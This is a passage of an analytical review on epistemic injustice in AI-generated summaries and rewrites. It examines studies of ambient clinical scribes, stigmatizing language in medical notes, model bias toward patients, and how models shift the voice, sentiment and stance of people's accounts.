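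Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, offer the broadest account of the problem. They describe four ways in which generative models can contribute to epistemic injustice:

- A model repeats and spreads prejudiced views from its training data.
- People deliberately use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group.
- A model lacks the cultural understanding to interpret some people's experiences, and so erases or distorts them.
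- A model gives some people worse information than others, for example because of the language they speak.

Repetition and misinterpretation matter most for summaries. Kay and colleagues call the model an "unwitting perpetrator" of the biases it repeats. They add that this kind of injustice also depends on people giving the technology too much credit and believing it over the person. Readers of a summary may not get to choose between the two, because they don't have the person's own words to compare.

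Their evidence, though, comes from tasks other than rewriting what somebody said. In one 2023 test, GPT-3.5 went along with 80 of 100 prompts that asked for false narratives. In another example from that year, the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same beaming American smile in imaginary group selfies. The smiles do suggest that a model can impose a dominant way of expressing feeling on people who might not share it.

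One answer to the puzzle about prejudice is to hold designers and institutions responsible. Della Croce points out that negligence in medical ethics includes unintentionally but carelessly exposing patients to an unreasonable risk of harm. A doctor who has never examined their own stereotypes can be negligent in this way. The argument is about doctors, but it extends fairly naturally to a company or hospital that introduces an AI scribe without checking how it words different patients' accounts.

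This has the advantage of identifying somebody who can fix the problem. Kay and colleagues report a case studied by Symons and Alvarado, in which a prisoner lost his chance of parole because of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. He stayed in prison even after he gave human supervisors evidence in his favor. Those supervisors could have listened to him, whatever one thinks of the program.

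But Fricker did not count carelessness as testimonial injustice, as the example of the sloppy web search shows. One could reply that the people who wrote the training text were prejudiced, and the developer carelessly passed their prejudice on. That reply works only if prejudice did shape the text, which is hard to establish even for the medical notes that researchers have studied most closely.

Another answer is that rewording can be an injustice because of its pattern of effects, even without prejudice. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, suggests that prejudice is not necessary for harming someone as a knower. Fricker herself allows that social power can operate without anyone exercising it, as when a group stops voting although nobody is excluding it. On this view, a model wrongs a group if it regularly makes that group's accounts less believable than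 they should be, whatever is going on inside the model.

An auditor can investigate this without settling whether software has attitudes. This answer also fits the way institutions buy software, since a hospital, an insurer and a benefits office might all use the same model. A pattern of wording could then follow a person from one to the next, much as Fricker's most serious prejudices do. It is hard to decide which patterns count, since reports may differ between groups only because the conversations covered different things. This answer also offers little to a person whose account one summary rewords unfairly for no systematic reason.

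The term "testimonial injustice" may not apply when software does the rewording. McWilliams writes in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker regards every testimonial injustice as culpable, both ethically and as a failure of reasoning. On this view, software cannot commit a testimonial injustice if it cannot be culpable.

Some uses of the term look stretched. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) writes that AI systems commit both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Her examples include recruitment software that ranked minority candidates below equally qualified ones and diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease twice as often as men. Both are serious failures, but ranking candidates is not the same as disbelieving what they said, and Lockwood attributes the diagnostic errors to data skewed toward male patients, which is a different problem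 from a missing concept.

Fricker concedes that her boundary is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent error a weak form of testimonial injustice. For summaries, it seems most accurate to say that the model can cause a credibility deficit but people are responsible for it. How much blame they deserve depends on what they know. A developer who could not have known that a scribe wrote *claims* more often about some patients has made an innocent mistake. If the developer releases the scribe after seeing test results that show this, calling it an injustice is reasonable and doesn't require attributing prejudice to the software.

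### Justified doubt and helpful translation

Doctors, social workers and interviewers have a duty to assess what people tell them, so doubt alone cannot be an injustice. Fricker would agree, because she judges doubt by whether the evidence supports it. Della Croce similarly argues that if a doctor is right to give less weight to the account of a patient experiencing psychosis, there is no testimonial injustice.

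Another, less comfortable example from Della Croce concerns a drug addict whom doctors rightly consider untrustworthy about events that affect treatment. One doctor might have a pharmacy record that contradicts the patient, while another has only the word "addict" to go on, but both would probably feel they were using professional judgment.

Kidd and Carel point out that patients may understand some aspects of their illness less well than their doctors do, but that this does not justify treating them as less credible about everything. A patient who cannot remember the dose of a diuretic may still know whether they took it.

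A duty to assess credibility also requires a way to assess it. A clinician can examine the patient or call the pharmacy, but a summarizer may have only the transcript. The summary can report a doubt the doctor expressed and the reason the doctor gave, but if nobody expressed any doubt, the summarizer has no grounds for adding the word *claims*.

There is also a good case for translating what people say into professional terms. Once a scan showed that uterine fibroids were causing Kathy's bleeding and faintness, she could have surgery. A diagnosis can also help a patient get sick pay or support at school when their own description might not be enough.

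This makes it hard to accept in full the argument in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) that people should be able to govern the terms others use to describe their experience, and that researchers should start from the vocabulary of the community they study. The paper draws on the experiences of trans women, for whom an outsider's label can amount to denying who they are. A patient who says "I can't stand up without feeling faint" has much less reason to resent the word *anemia*.

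But "anxiety" was a professional translation too, and it delayed Kathy's treatment. Translation is riskiest when it removes the description a later reader would need to disagree with it. A note that read "faint on standing during heavy periods, probably anxiety" would have been wrong about the cause, but it would have given the next doctor a reason to reconsider the diagnosis, which "anxious about her periods" would not.

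### More than a difference between groups

Suppose an audit finds that a model writes *claims* twice as often for one group of patients as for another. Demographic parity, a common fairness metric, would require equal rates. Lockwood objects that such metrics can leave out whose perspective shaped the definition of fairness.

Fricker's theory uses a different standard, which compares how much a speaker is believed with what the evidence supports, rather than with how much other speakers are believed. A model that wrote that every patient *claims* to be in pain would show no gap between groups, but it would encourage readers to believe every patient too little. A gap might also be fair if the evidence differed between groups. This standard is hard to turn into a test because someone has to decide what the evidence supports.

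The theory also explains why a slanted summary can wrong someone even if their treatment stays the same. Giving others information is part of being a knower, and a person can be wronged in that role. The reader loses something too, because, as Fricker points out, a listener who wrongly rejects what a speaker knows remains ignorant of it. Some of the wrongs she and Dotson describe would not show up in a count of doubting words, as with the interviewee who supposedly felt "rejected".

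However, the theory doesn't provide a way to determine how much belief a particular speaker deserves. Fricker accepts that "no precise science" governs such judgments, and Della Croce doubts that anyone could draw a clear line between justified and unjustified medical authority. The theory also doesn't settle which description is better when the speaker and the professional both have a workable one. If a group had no part in making the official concept, that is a reason to listen to its alternative, but it doesn't prove the alternative right in every case.

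A speaker may not want a summary to preserve even their own concepts. Fricker describes how Alice Walker's parents, in the segregated American South, taught their children to see white people as "very stunted". They had good reasons to keep that understanding within the family. Similarly, someone might use a word freely with an interviewer they trust but not want it in a file that an employer or a government office could read. A summarizer could not tell this from the transcript, so somebody would have to ask the speaker.

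## Do AI scribes remove stigmatizing language or pass it on?

An ambient AI scribe produces most of the words in a draft note, and the clinician decides which to change. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 framework for evaluating these tools, notes that clinicians described patients unequally long before AI, so the useful question is whether scribes "amplify, attenuate, or shift" the pattern. A scribe might leave out the *insists* that a doctor habitually writes, or it might reproduce that habit from the notes in its training data. It might also distort patients' accounts in ways a human writer wouldn't.

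### From the conversation to the signed note

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains how AI scribes work. A microphone records the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and further processing labels who said what. A language model then writes a draft from the transcript, following instructions about format, and the clinician edits and signs it. Each stage uses only the output of the previous one, so if a patient winces or points to where it hurts, the draft won't include it unless somebody describes it aloud.

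Transcription software can make more errors for some speakers than for others. Kuhn cites a study of home nursing visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for white patients. The study did not test complete scribes, but a garbled answer could make a patient who spoke clearly look confused. If the software mislabels the speakers, the note can also present a clinician's question as the patient's statement.

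AI scribes can also pass on an interpreter's mistakes. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues had medical students act out five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. Ten of the mistakes changed what the patient or caregiver had said. One commercial scribe included eight of these in its notes, and another included all ten. The other ten mistakes changed what the clinician had said, and the scribes included only three and two of them. In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one scribe's note recorded "no other hearing problems".

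Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the models may give some speakers more weight than others. Most of the results could also be explained more simply if the scribes followed whatever somebody said in English. But that doesn't explain how one scribe twice recovered a detail from the Spanish that the interpreter had left out. The study used 20 scripted mistakes, which is too few to determine the cause.

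The language model then has to leave out most of the conversation, as clinicians do when they write notes themselves. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions with the therapists' own notes, which contained about one word for every thirteen spoken. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* (Ursin and Salloch, 2026) reports that vendors often advertise that their scribes keep only the "useful" information that fits the SOAP template. These scribes are therefore designed to omit small talk about a patient's home or job, although Ursin and Salloch add that doctors rarely wrote it down either.

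AI scribes can also translate ordinary speech into medical language. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked, "could you hear any voices". The scribe recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", using the traditional medical verb. The clinician praised this as a very good interpretation, but the researchers cautioned that the phrase may imply a more explicit assessment than the clinician made.

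Clinicians can correct all of this before they sign, but they vary greatly in how much they change. Taylor, Jost and colleagues followed 31 physicians who tried a scribe in 2024 (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). In the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, with individual physicians' averages ranging from 2 to 69 percent. They left 15 percent of the notes unchanged.

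### Listed words before and after editing

*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of stigmatizing language in AI scribes' drafts. The drafts came from the outpatient clinics of one California health system, which tried two commercial scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. The researchers compared 66,297 sections of the drafts with the versions that clinicians signed, using a program that searched both versions for 251 terms from earlier lists of stigmatizing language.

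Listed terms appeared in 21.4 percent of the draft sections and 24.0 percent of the final ones. Clinicians removed 4,014 mentions of these terms and added 7,253. In 72.4 percent of sections, neither version had a listed term. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' edits can add more stigmatizing language than they remove in records that begin as AI drafts.

That would be a striking result, since hospitals rely on the clinician's review to catch the software's mistakes, but it depends on a word list that counts a lot of ordinary medical prose. The word *control* accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, or 35 percent. A doctor might use it to blame a patient for poor control of their diabetes, but also to record that their blood pressure is under good control. *Failure* is on the list too, and it raises the same doubt as in Himmelstein and colleagues' study. The list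 even counts *non-alcoholic*, which commonly appears in the name of a liver disease and means that drinking did not cause it.

The table shows some of the most frequent terms, each with an invented example of a harmless use. The published counts cover only the 30 most common terms in each version. *Apparently* is not among the 30 for the drafts, so it appeared there at most 38 times.

| Listed term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final notes | A harmless use |
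|---|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 | "asthma under good control" |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 | "believes the rash began in May" |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 | "unsure which vaccine she had" |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 | "heart failure" |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 | "kidney function has declined" |
| states | 360 | 1,674 | "states the pain began on Monday" |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 | "apparently had a scan elsewhere" |

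The first five terms make up three-quarters of all mentions in the drafts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts individual terms and misses context. They say their percentages agree with earlier research, but earlier estimates vary so widely depending on how they define stigmatizing language that almost any result would agree with some of them.

The study also lacks the two comparisons that would show whether AI scribes remove stigmatizing language or pass it on. The researchers had no transcripts, so they could not tell whether a listed word in a draft came from the patient, the doctor speaking aloud, or the model. They also could not tell whether 24.0 percent is more or less than the same clinicians would have produced unaided, because they had no notes those clinicians wrote without a scribe. Even if a scribe halved a doctor's use of *refused*, the study would still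 show the doctor adding it. The researchers recommend both comparisons for future work.

Asking clinicians directly gives a very different figure. The physicians in the 2024 pilot rated 356 drafts describing their own conversations with patients and reported bias in only four (1.1 percent). Taylor and colleagues asked them whether each draft included or omitted anything that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable groups, which is a much narrower test than the presence of a listed word. Doctors may also miss wording that a patient would resent. In an August 2025 editorial, *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis identify patients' and caregivers' own views as the research gap that other papers mention most often.

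### Why clinicians add "states" and "apparently"

Between draft and final note, *states* rose by 1,314 mentions and *apparently* by at least 1,110, which together make up about three-quarters of the net rise of 3,239. The case that clinicians add stigma therefore depends heavily on what they mean by these two words.

Clinicians may be discounting the patient, since writing *states* avoids confirming what the patient said and *apparently* can sound openly skeptical. *Declined*, *refused*, *reluctant* and *failed* also became more common, which fits this reading. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that clinicians introduced negative descriptions of patients' behavior, such as *poor historian*, *unreliable* and *nonadherence*. However, clinicians added those three terms only 36 times in 66,297 sections.

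Alternatively, the clinicians may be restoring an attribution that the draft dropped. If the model turned a patient's account into a plain statement of fact, a clinician who did not witness the event has good reason to put the source back. In interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system, Guo and colleagues heard that drafts needed editing partly because of "overconfident statements without evidence" and mistakes about who had said what.

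Some of the added words may have little to do with whether the clinician believes the patient. The list seems to exclude *reports* and *denies*, which are so common in medical notes that they would dominate the counts. A clinician who changed "patient reports" to "patient states" would then be counted as adding a stigmatizing term, without expressing any more or less belief in the patient's account. A clinician might also write *apparently* about something in another hospital's letter, which has no bearing on the patient's honesty.

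A companion study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), looked at hedging, the wording that makes a statement less certain. Zhou, Guo and colleagues matched the sentences in 62,811 draft sections with their final versions and searched the rewritten passages for 536 hedging terms. Clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. Their rewriting made 3,440 sections more uncertain and 2,516 more certain, and about nine in ten sections had no such change. The most common substitution was *possibly* for *likely*, made 71 times.

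The evidence for growing uncertainty is weaker than those totals suggest, because the clinicians' versions were also longer. In sections with a hedge before or after the edit, the rewritten text grew by 55 percent, from an average of 12.8 words to 19.8, while the number of hedges rose by 49 percent, so the new text had slightly fewer hedges per word. The list also contains 386 terms that indicate uncertainty and only 46 that indicate certainty, so a longer passage will tend to score as more uncertain even if the clinician's confidence hasn't changed. The second most common substitution was *if* for *or*, which may have nothing to do with confidence.

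Changing *likely* to *possibly* lowers the stated confidence, but usually in a diagnosis, which is the clinician's own claim. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that a phrase such as *low suspicion* can protect them legally. A doctor hedging for that reason may write *possibly* about a viral infection while fully believing the patient's description of the symptoms. *States* and *apparently*, by contrast, usually concern what somebody else has said.

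In the hedging study, clinicians replaced 52,542 sentences but inserted 165,939 new ones, so many of the added uses of *states* may be in sentences that had no counterpart in the draft. In those cases, the clinician was neither casting doubt on the draft's version nor correcting it. Zhou and colleagues could check this by classifying each added *states* in their existing data as replacing a plain assertion, replacing another verb or appearing in a new sentence.

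Until someone does, it seems at least as likely that clinicians add *states* to restore an attribution as that they add it out of disbelief. *Apparently* is harder to excuse, because *she says* would identify the source without hinting at doubt. A later reader sees only the finished sentence, so the clinician's motive makes no difference to them.

Clinicians' edits can replace the patient's vocabulary without adding any word from a stigma list. Drafts at the same health system often used everyday phrasing. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted 7,576 places where clinicians replaced it with clinical terms, in 5.8 percent of 71,173 sections. The clinical terms may help the next doctor, but they move the note away from how the patient described the problem.

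### Comparing drafts with what people said

A newer study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), had the transcripts that the California studies lacked. It ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. One AI model flagged possible errors. That model and one from another developer then each tried to refute every serious one, and a third model settled their disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3 percent of the notes. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they saw.

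Several kinds of error suggest that drafts lose track of where information came from. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included a physical examination describing the rash. Another note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements, and got the number wrong. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

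Later readers will mistake the patient's account in the telephone examinations for a professional observation, which gives it more authority than it should have. If a clinician corrected such an entry to "patient states that the rash is red," a program that counts *states* as stigmatizing would score the correction as harm.

Other errors damage the patient's credibility. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Anyone who later compared that note with an accurate one might conclude that the patient had changed their story. A search for doubting language would probably miss this error, since *denies* is a routine word in clinical notes.

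The reported error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. The model confirmed 9.3 percent when told to refute any finding it defensibly could, and 79.0 percent when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. It is also unknown how often scribes record a patient's account as if it were an examination. The confirmed cases came from ten consultations, and Fox and colleagues did not know how many of the others took place remotely.

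The study used actors and invented scenarios in simulated encounters, and the products it tested may differ from the ones in California. None of its error categories covers wording that doubts, blames or demeans a patient. The study supports the view that some of the clinicians' added attributions were repairs, but it doesn't show whether scribes soften or reproduce stigmatizing language that a doctor speaks aloud.

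A better test would check every negative term in a draft against the recording. It would also need to allow for observations that nobody said aloud. Hossain and colleagues warn that studies often treat the clinician's note as complete and correct. If the clinician wrote down something they saw but did not mention, such a study counts its absence from the draft as the model's error. If the model kept a patient's remark that the clinician would have left out, the study may count that as an error too. A scribe that preserved more of the patient's perspective could therefore score worse.

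### When a model reads a stigmatizing note

Once a stigmatizing phrase enters the record, other software may read it, such as a language model that a hospital uses to summarize a patient's old notes or suggest treatment. Experiments with human readers have found that harsh wording leads to less intensive treatment of pain. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond the same way.

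The researchers wrote notes about invented patients with four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Each note had a neutral version and versions with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, seven each to doubt, blame or malign the patient. Vital signs and laboratory results were the same in every version. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, then chose one of four courses of action. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, the choices were to continue the current plan, order a scan, refer him to a surgeon, or both order the scan and refer him. The researchers scored the least responsive choice 0, the two intermediate choices 50 and the most comprehensive choice 100. The models also filled in a questionnaire about their attitude toward the patient.

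All nine models tended to choose less treatment after reading the harsher notes. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated name, age, race or gender. Language expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most, while language expressing blame worsened the attitude scores most.

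The treatment scores fell furthest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no laboratory test or scan can confirm the condition, so a model has little evidence to offset the doubt. If so, the wording of a summary matters most for patients whose only evidence is their own account.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies, but only on the most affected model for each condition. The first was extended reasoning, in which the model works through the case at length before choosing. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of harsh phrases grew. The second, having the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the rewrite, helped less than extended reasoning. In the main experiment, they had turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the results may overstate the problem for a system that normally reasons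 at length.

The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The models had to pick one of four options, so they could not ask a question, look up a prescription record or recommend something else. The scoring also counts more treatment as better, which isn't always true of a scan or a large dose of an opioid. Real charts are longer and messier than a one-page vignette, so a harsh sentence might matter less among hundreds of others, or more if several doctors had copied it. The models date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released stronger ones.

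Some of the paired notes also differ in more than tone. In the neutral note about sickle cell disease, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", whereas in the harsh one he frequently overuses it and runs out early. Those are different claims, and a careful doctor might respond differently to them. The full set of 21 phrases therefore mixes bias with new information. The doubting phrases are a fairer test, because many of them only change "has been following" to "insists that he has been following". They also lowered treatment scores the most.

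The same problem may help explain why rewriting worked poorly. Huang and colleagues infer that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language even though it influences them. But the researchers told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing, so a rewrite that followed those instructions would have kept the claim about frequent overuse.

A model that has only a harsh note cannot recover reasons the note left out. In the neutral note about knee pain, the patient "did not have time to attend" an exercise class, while in the harsh one he "no-showed". A model can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but nothing in the harsh note shows that he was short of time. A scribe working from the recording could include that reason if the patient gave it during the visit.

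## What do models change in anyone's account?

Most studies of slanted wording compare groups of speakers, so they would miss it if a model reworded everyone's account in the same way.

Shifts of this kind are hard to see in summaries, because summarizing involves both leaving things out and rewording. If someone writes "I can't stop crying" and the summary describes them only as upset, the model may have dropped the crying as a detail or kept it in milder words. Rewriting studies help separate the two because researchers ask a model to rewrite a text at roughly the same length. The model has no need to leave anything out, so most of the changes should be in the wording. But researchers don't always fix the length exactly, and a model told to "improve" a story may still add or cut things.

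### Three hundred stories, nine rewrites each

For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen gave 300 first-person stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from oral-history transcripts, Reddit posts and similar sources, and averaged 244 words. Each model rewrote every story once for each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", and another to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". The third was simply "Please rewrite the following story."

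All three models changed all 13 style features that van Nuenen measured, and in the same direction. Under the first prompt, contractions fell by 31 percent on average and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while words became longer and the vocabulary more varied. The word "improve" apparently did not cause these changes, because the plain request to rewrite had about the same effect. The rewrites also became harder to tell apart. A program that matched each one to an original by style was correct 14 percent of the time for GPT-5.4 and less than 2 percent of the time for the other two models.

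Contractions fell most in the oral-history transcripts and hardly changed in written recollections, which were already fairly formal. The models seem to make everything read more like edited prose, so spoken accounts change the most. This is a worrying sign for summaries of interviews and medical consultations, although the study didn't include any.

Van Nuenen also measured how the narrator tells the story. The rewrites had fewer clauses about doing or perceiving ("I walked," "I saw") and more clauses looking back ("I now realize"). They also had fewer causal connectives, such as *because*, and more abstract nouns, such as *situation*. The narrator sounds more like someone who has already made sense of the events than someone in the middle of them.

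The table shows how much asking models to preserve the author's voice helped. It reports some changes as effect sizes, meaning the average change divided by a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Feature | Asked to improve the story | Asked to improve it and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Down 31% | Roughly unchanged |
| First-person pronouns | Down 9% | Still down, by nearly as much |
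| Emotion words | Up 14% | Still up, by less than half as much |
| Variety of vocabulary | Up 53% | Up 35% |
| Clauses of action or perception | Down (effect size 0.31) | Almost unchanged |
| Abstract nouns | Up (0.58) | Still up, by about a quarter as much |
| Looking back | Up (0.49) | Still up |
| Causal connectives | Down (0.47) | Still down |

Across the 13 style features, the request cut the average effect by 32 percent, from 1.11 to 0.76. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The table only partly supports this, because the request restored nearly all the contractions and action clauses the models had removed, while the looking back they had added remained.

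Asking a model to preserve the author's voice can also backfire. One writer had messaged a stranger out of worry and felt very happy afterward at having made someone's day better. When Claude was asked to preserve the writer's voice, it described the feeling as "Not proud, not accomplished", just quietly happy. The writer had not mentioned pride, but a reader would think the writer had denied feeling it.

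The drop in the use of *because* may matter most to someone explaining how something happened to them. The measure only counts connectives, though, so it can miss a reason that the rewrite keeps by putting it in the next sentence. Van Nuenen also did not test which of these changes readers would notice.

### A break-up, before and after

One of the stories is about a recent school-leaver's break-up. In one long sentence, the writer explains that the couple split up mutually over the phone, agreeing that they kept having an argument they weren't mature enough to settle, and ends, "but I'm absolutely broken." The passage closes with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying."

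When asked to improve the story, GPT-5.4 corrected the spelling and split the long sentence into several shorter ones. "Even so, I am absolutely broken" now stands alone, after an orderly explanation of the decision. At the end, the writer "cannot" stop crying. Van Nuenen argues that the breathless original conveys how overwhelmed the writer is, while the rewrite sounds composed. That seems right about these two texts, but it is weak evidence for a general claim because the paper's examples were chosen for their large changes.

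Some smaller changes, which a faithfulness check would probably pass, affect what the writer appears to be saying. The rewrite changes "we have a reoccurring issue" to "there was a recurring issue", which makes a problem the couple might still solve sound closed. It also turns what the two of them agreed on the phone into what "we both knew", a stronger claim about the boyfriend. It adds a *because* as well, although the average rewrite had fewer of them.

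### Does the meaning survive?

Van Nuenen checked the content of the rewrites with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Two texts get a similarity score of 1 if their lists point in the same direction. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90 against their originals, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the style and kept the content.

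Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, partly with the same embedding model. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's revision. Three smaller models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) revised the same first drafts. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

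In one essay, a student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to revise for grammar, Claude-haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the student's conclusion. The model kept that conclusion but removed the "perhaps".

Both findings can be true because a high similarity score is weak evidence that any particular claim survived the rewrite. It shows that a rewrite is much closer to its original than to an unrelated story, as almost any rewrite would be. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument but keeps its subject and nearly all its vocabulary. The findings also come from different kinds of text. A story about a break-up has no thesis to reverse, so its meaning is more likely to change through tone and small details.

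The evidence that models change meaning when asked only to fix grammar is weaker than the main analysis suggests. In that analysis, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the expert's feedback along with the request. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice, so a model told to fix only the grammar also had a list of other things to fix. Without the feedback, the average shift under the grammar prompt was 0.010 to 0.013 on one of the paper's scales. With it, the shifts for gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini were 0.033 and 0.042, about three times as large. The label "minimal" for another condition is also misleading, because the prompt said to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

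A broader request can lead a model to change who is to blame in an account. One student's essay opens with a car accident in which friends of her roommate swerved into a tree on a slippery road. It then lists things that affect drivers in general, including tiredness, distraction and alcohol. Gpt-5-mini's general revision says that "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention helped cause this accident, a claim the student never made. It also ends by supporting the continued development of self-driving cars, while the student's own revision came out more firmly against them.

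As that example shows, people also change their arguments when they revise. But the model's changes were guesses about what the student thought, while she was entitled to change her own mind.

### From rewriting to summarizing

Summarizing also involves selecting what to keep, and most of the research on it uses older models. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of the sentiment study described earlier. The four models it tested changed a text's sentiment label (positive, neutral or negative) in about 15 to 35 percent of product review summaries and 22 to 26 percent of news interview summaries.

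Summaries rarely changed positive to negative or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral in reviews and from negative to neutral in interviews, although nearly as many interview summaries went from neutral to negative.

One reviewer calls a tablet fun and useful, complains about its storage, says they still enjoy it "most of the time", and ends by returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions one set of good points, then the faults and the return. The sentiment label changed from neutral to negative, which is arguably fair given that the reviewer returned the tablet. But the summary lost the reviewer's wavering, which was much of what the review conveyed.

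The lower figures are less certain because another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels, and it matched reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time in a test. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, about 15 percent of pairs would contain at least one mistake, which is as large as the whole effect for three of the four models. The mistakes are probably related, since both texts describe the same product, so they would explain less of the effect than that, but the lowest rates may still reflect fairly little real change.

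The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers more models, including Gemma-3-27B-IT according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, and reports an average of 26 percent. It also tested readers. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 70 people read strongly positive or negative reviews, or AI summaries of them. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product in 52 percent of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that summaries usually toned down praise, so a three-way label may miss whatever persuaded these readers.

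Pastorino and Moosavi compared how often models' summaries contained framing with how often the BBC's own one-sentence summaries did, which makes more sense than expecting no framing at all. In political news, about 53 percent of the BBC's summaries contained framing, and nearly all the most capable models exceeded that rate.

Three AI models voted on whether each of the 15,499 summaries was framed, and experts labeled 320 of them as a check. The experts agreed with 78 percent of the "framed" verdicts and judged 16 percent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two rates to correct the totals, so no system's corrected share of framed summaries can be below 16 percent or above 78 percent. The correction assumes that the three models were equally reliable in judging every system. The labels describe only the summary, so a system that repeated an article's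 slant would look the same as one that introduced its own.

Models given extra training on BBC summaries framed less than the same models without it. This suggests that the amount of framing depends partly on house style, which a developer can change.

The systems in that benchmark range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the first version of the Alessa study used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Phi-3. Newer studies don't always use newer models. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to summarize Reddit posts and news, first on example summaries and then on people's preferences between summaries. They report that the preference training reduced the variation in sentiment by 30 to 40 percent. Three human raters also found the summaries more neutral after this training.

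Their explanation is less convincing. They mostly blame a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. But the earlier version wrote the more emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more emotion, but they found that it preserved less. The result also seems to conflict with the rise in emotion words that van Nuenen found, though the two studies measured emotion differently, and a rewrite has room for extra feeling that a short summary may leave out to save space.

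### What happens to a mild opinion?

The newest evidence concerns opinions and includes more recent models. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on a debate topic such as raising fuel tax. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed, much as someone might ask a model what a message says. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 topics.

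None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time with the standard prompts. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered the strong positions, but it recovered "agree" only 14.7 percent of the time and "disagree" 13.6 percent. Most mild opinions came out as strong ones. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and reason for longer raised its overall rate from 59 to 78 percent, but turning mild opinions into strong ones remained the most common error.

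An exact match on a five-point scale is a strict test, and no real person held these opinions. A short argument for a position may also give few signs that the writer only mildly agrees with it. But a summarizer also has to tell mild opinions from strong ones in a real person's account, and people with mild opinions presumably want readers to know their opinions are mild.

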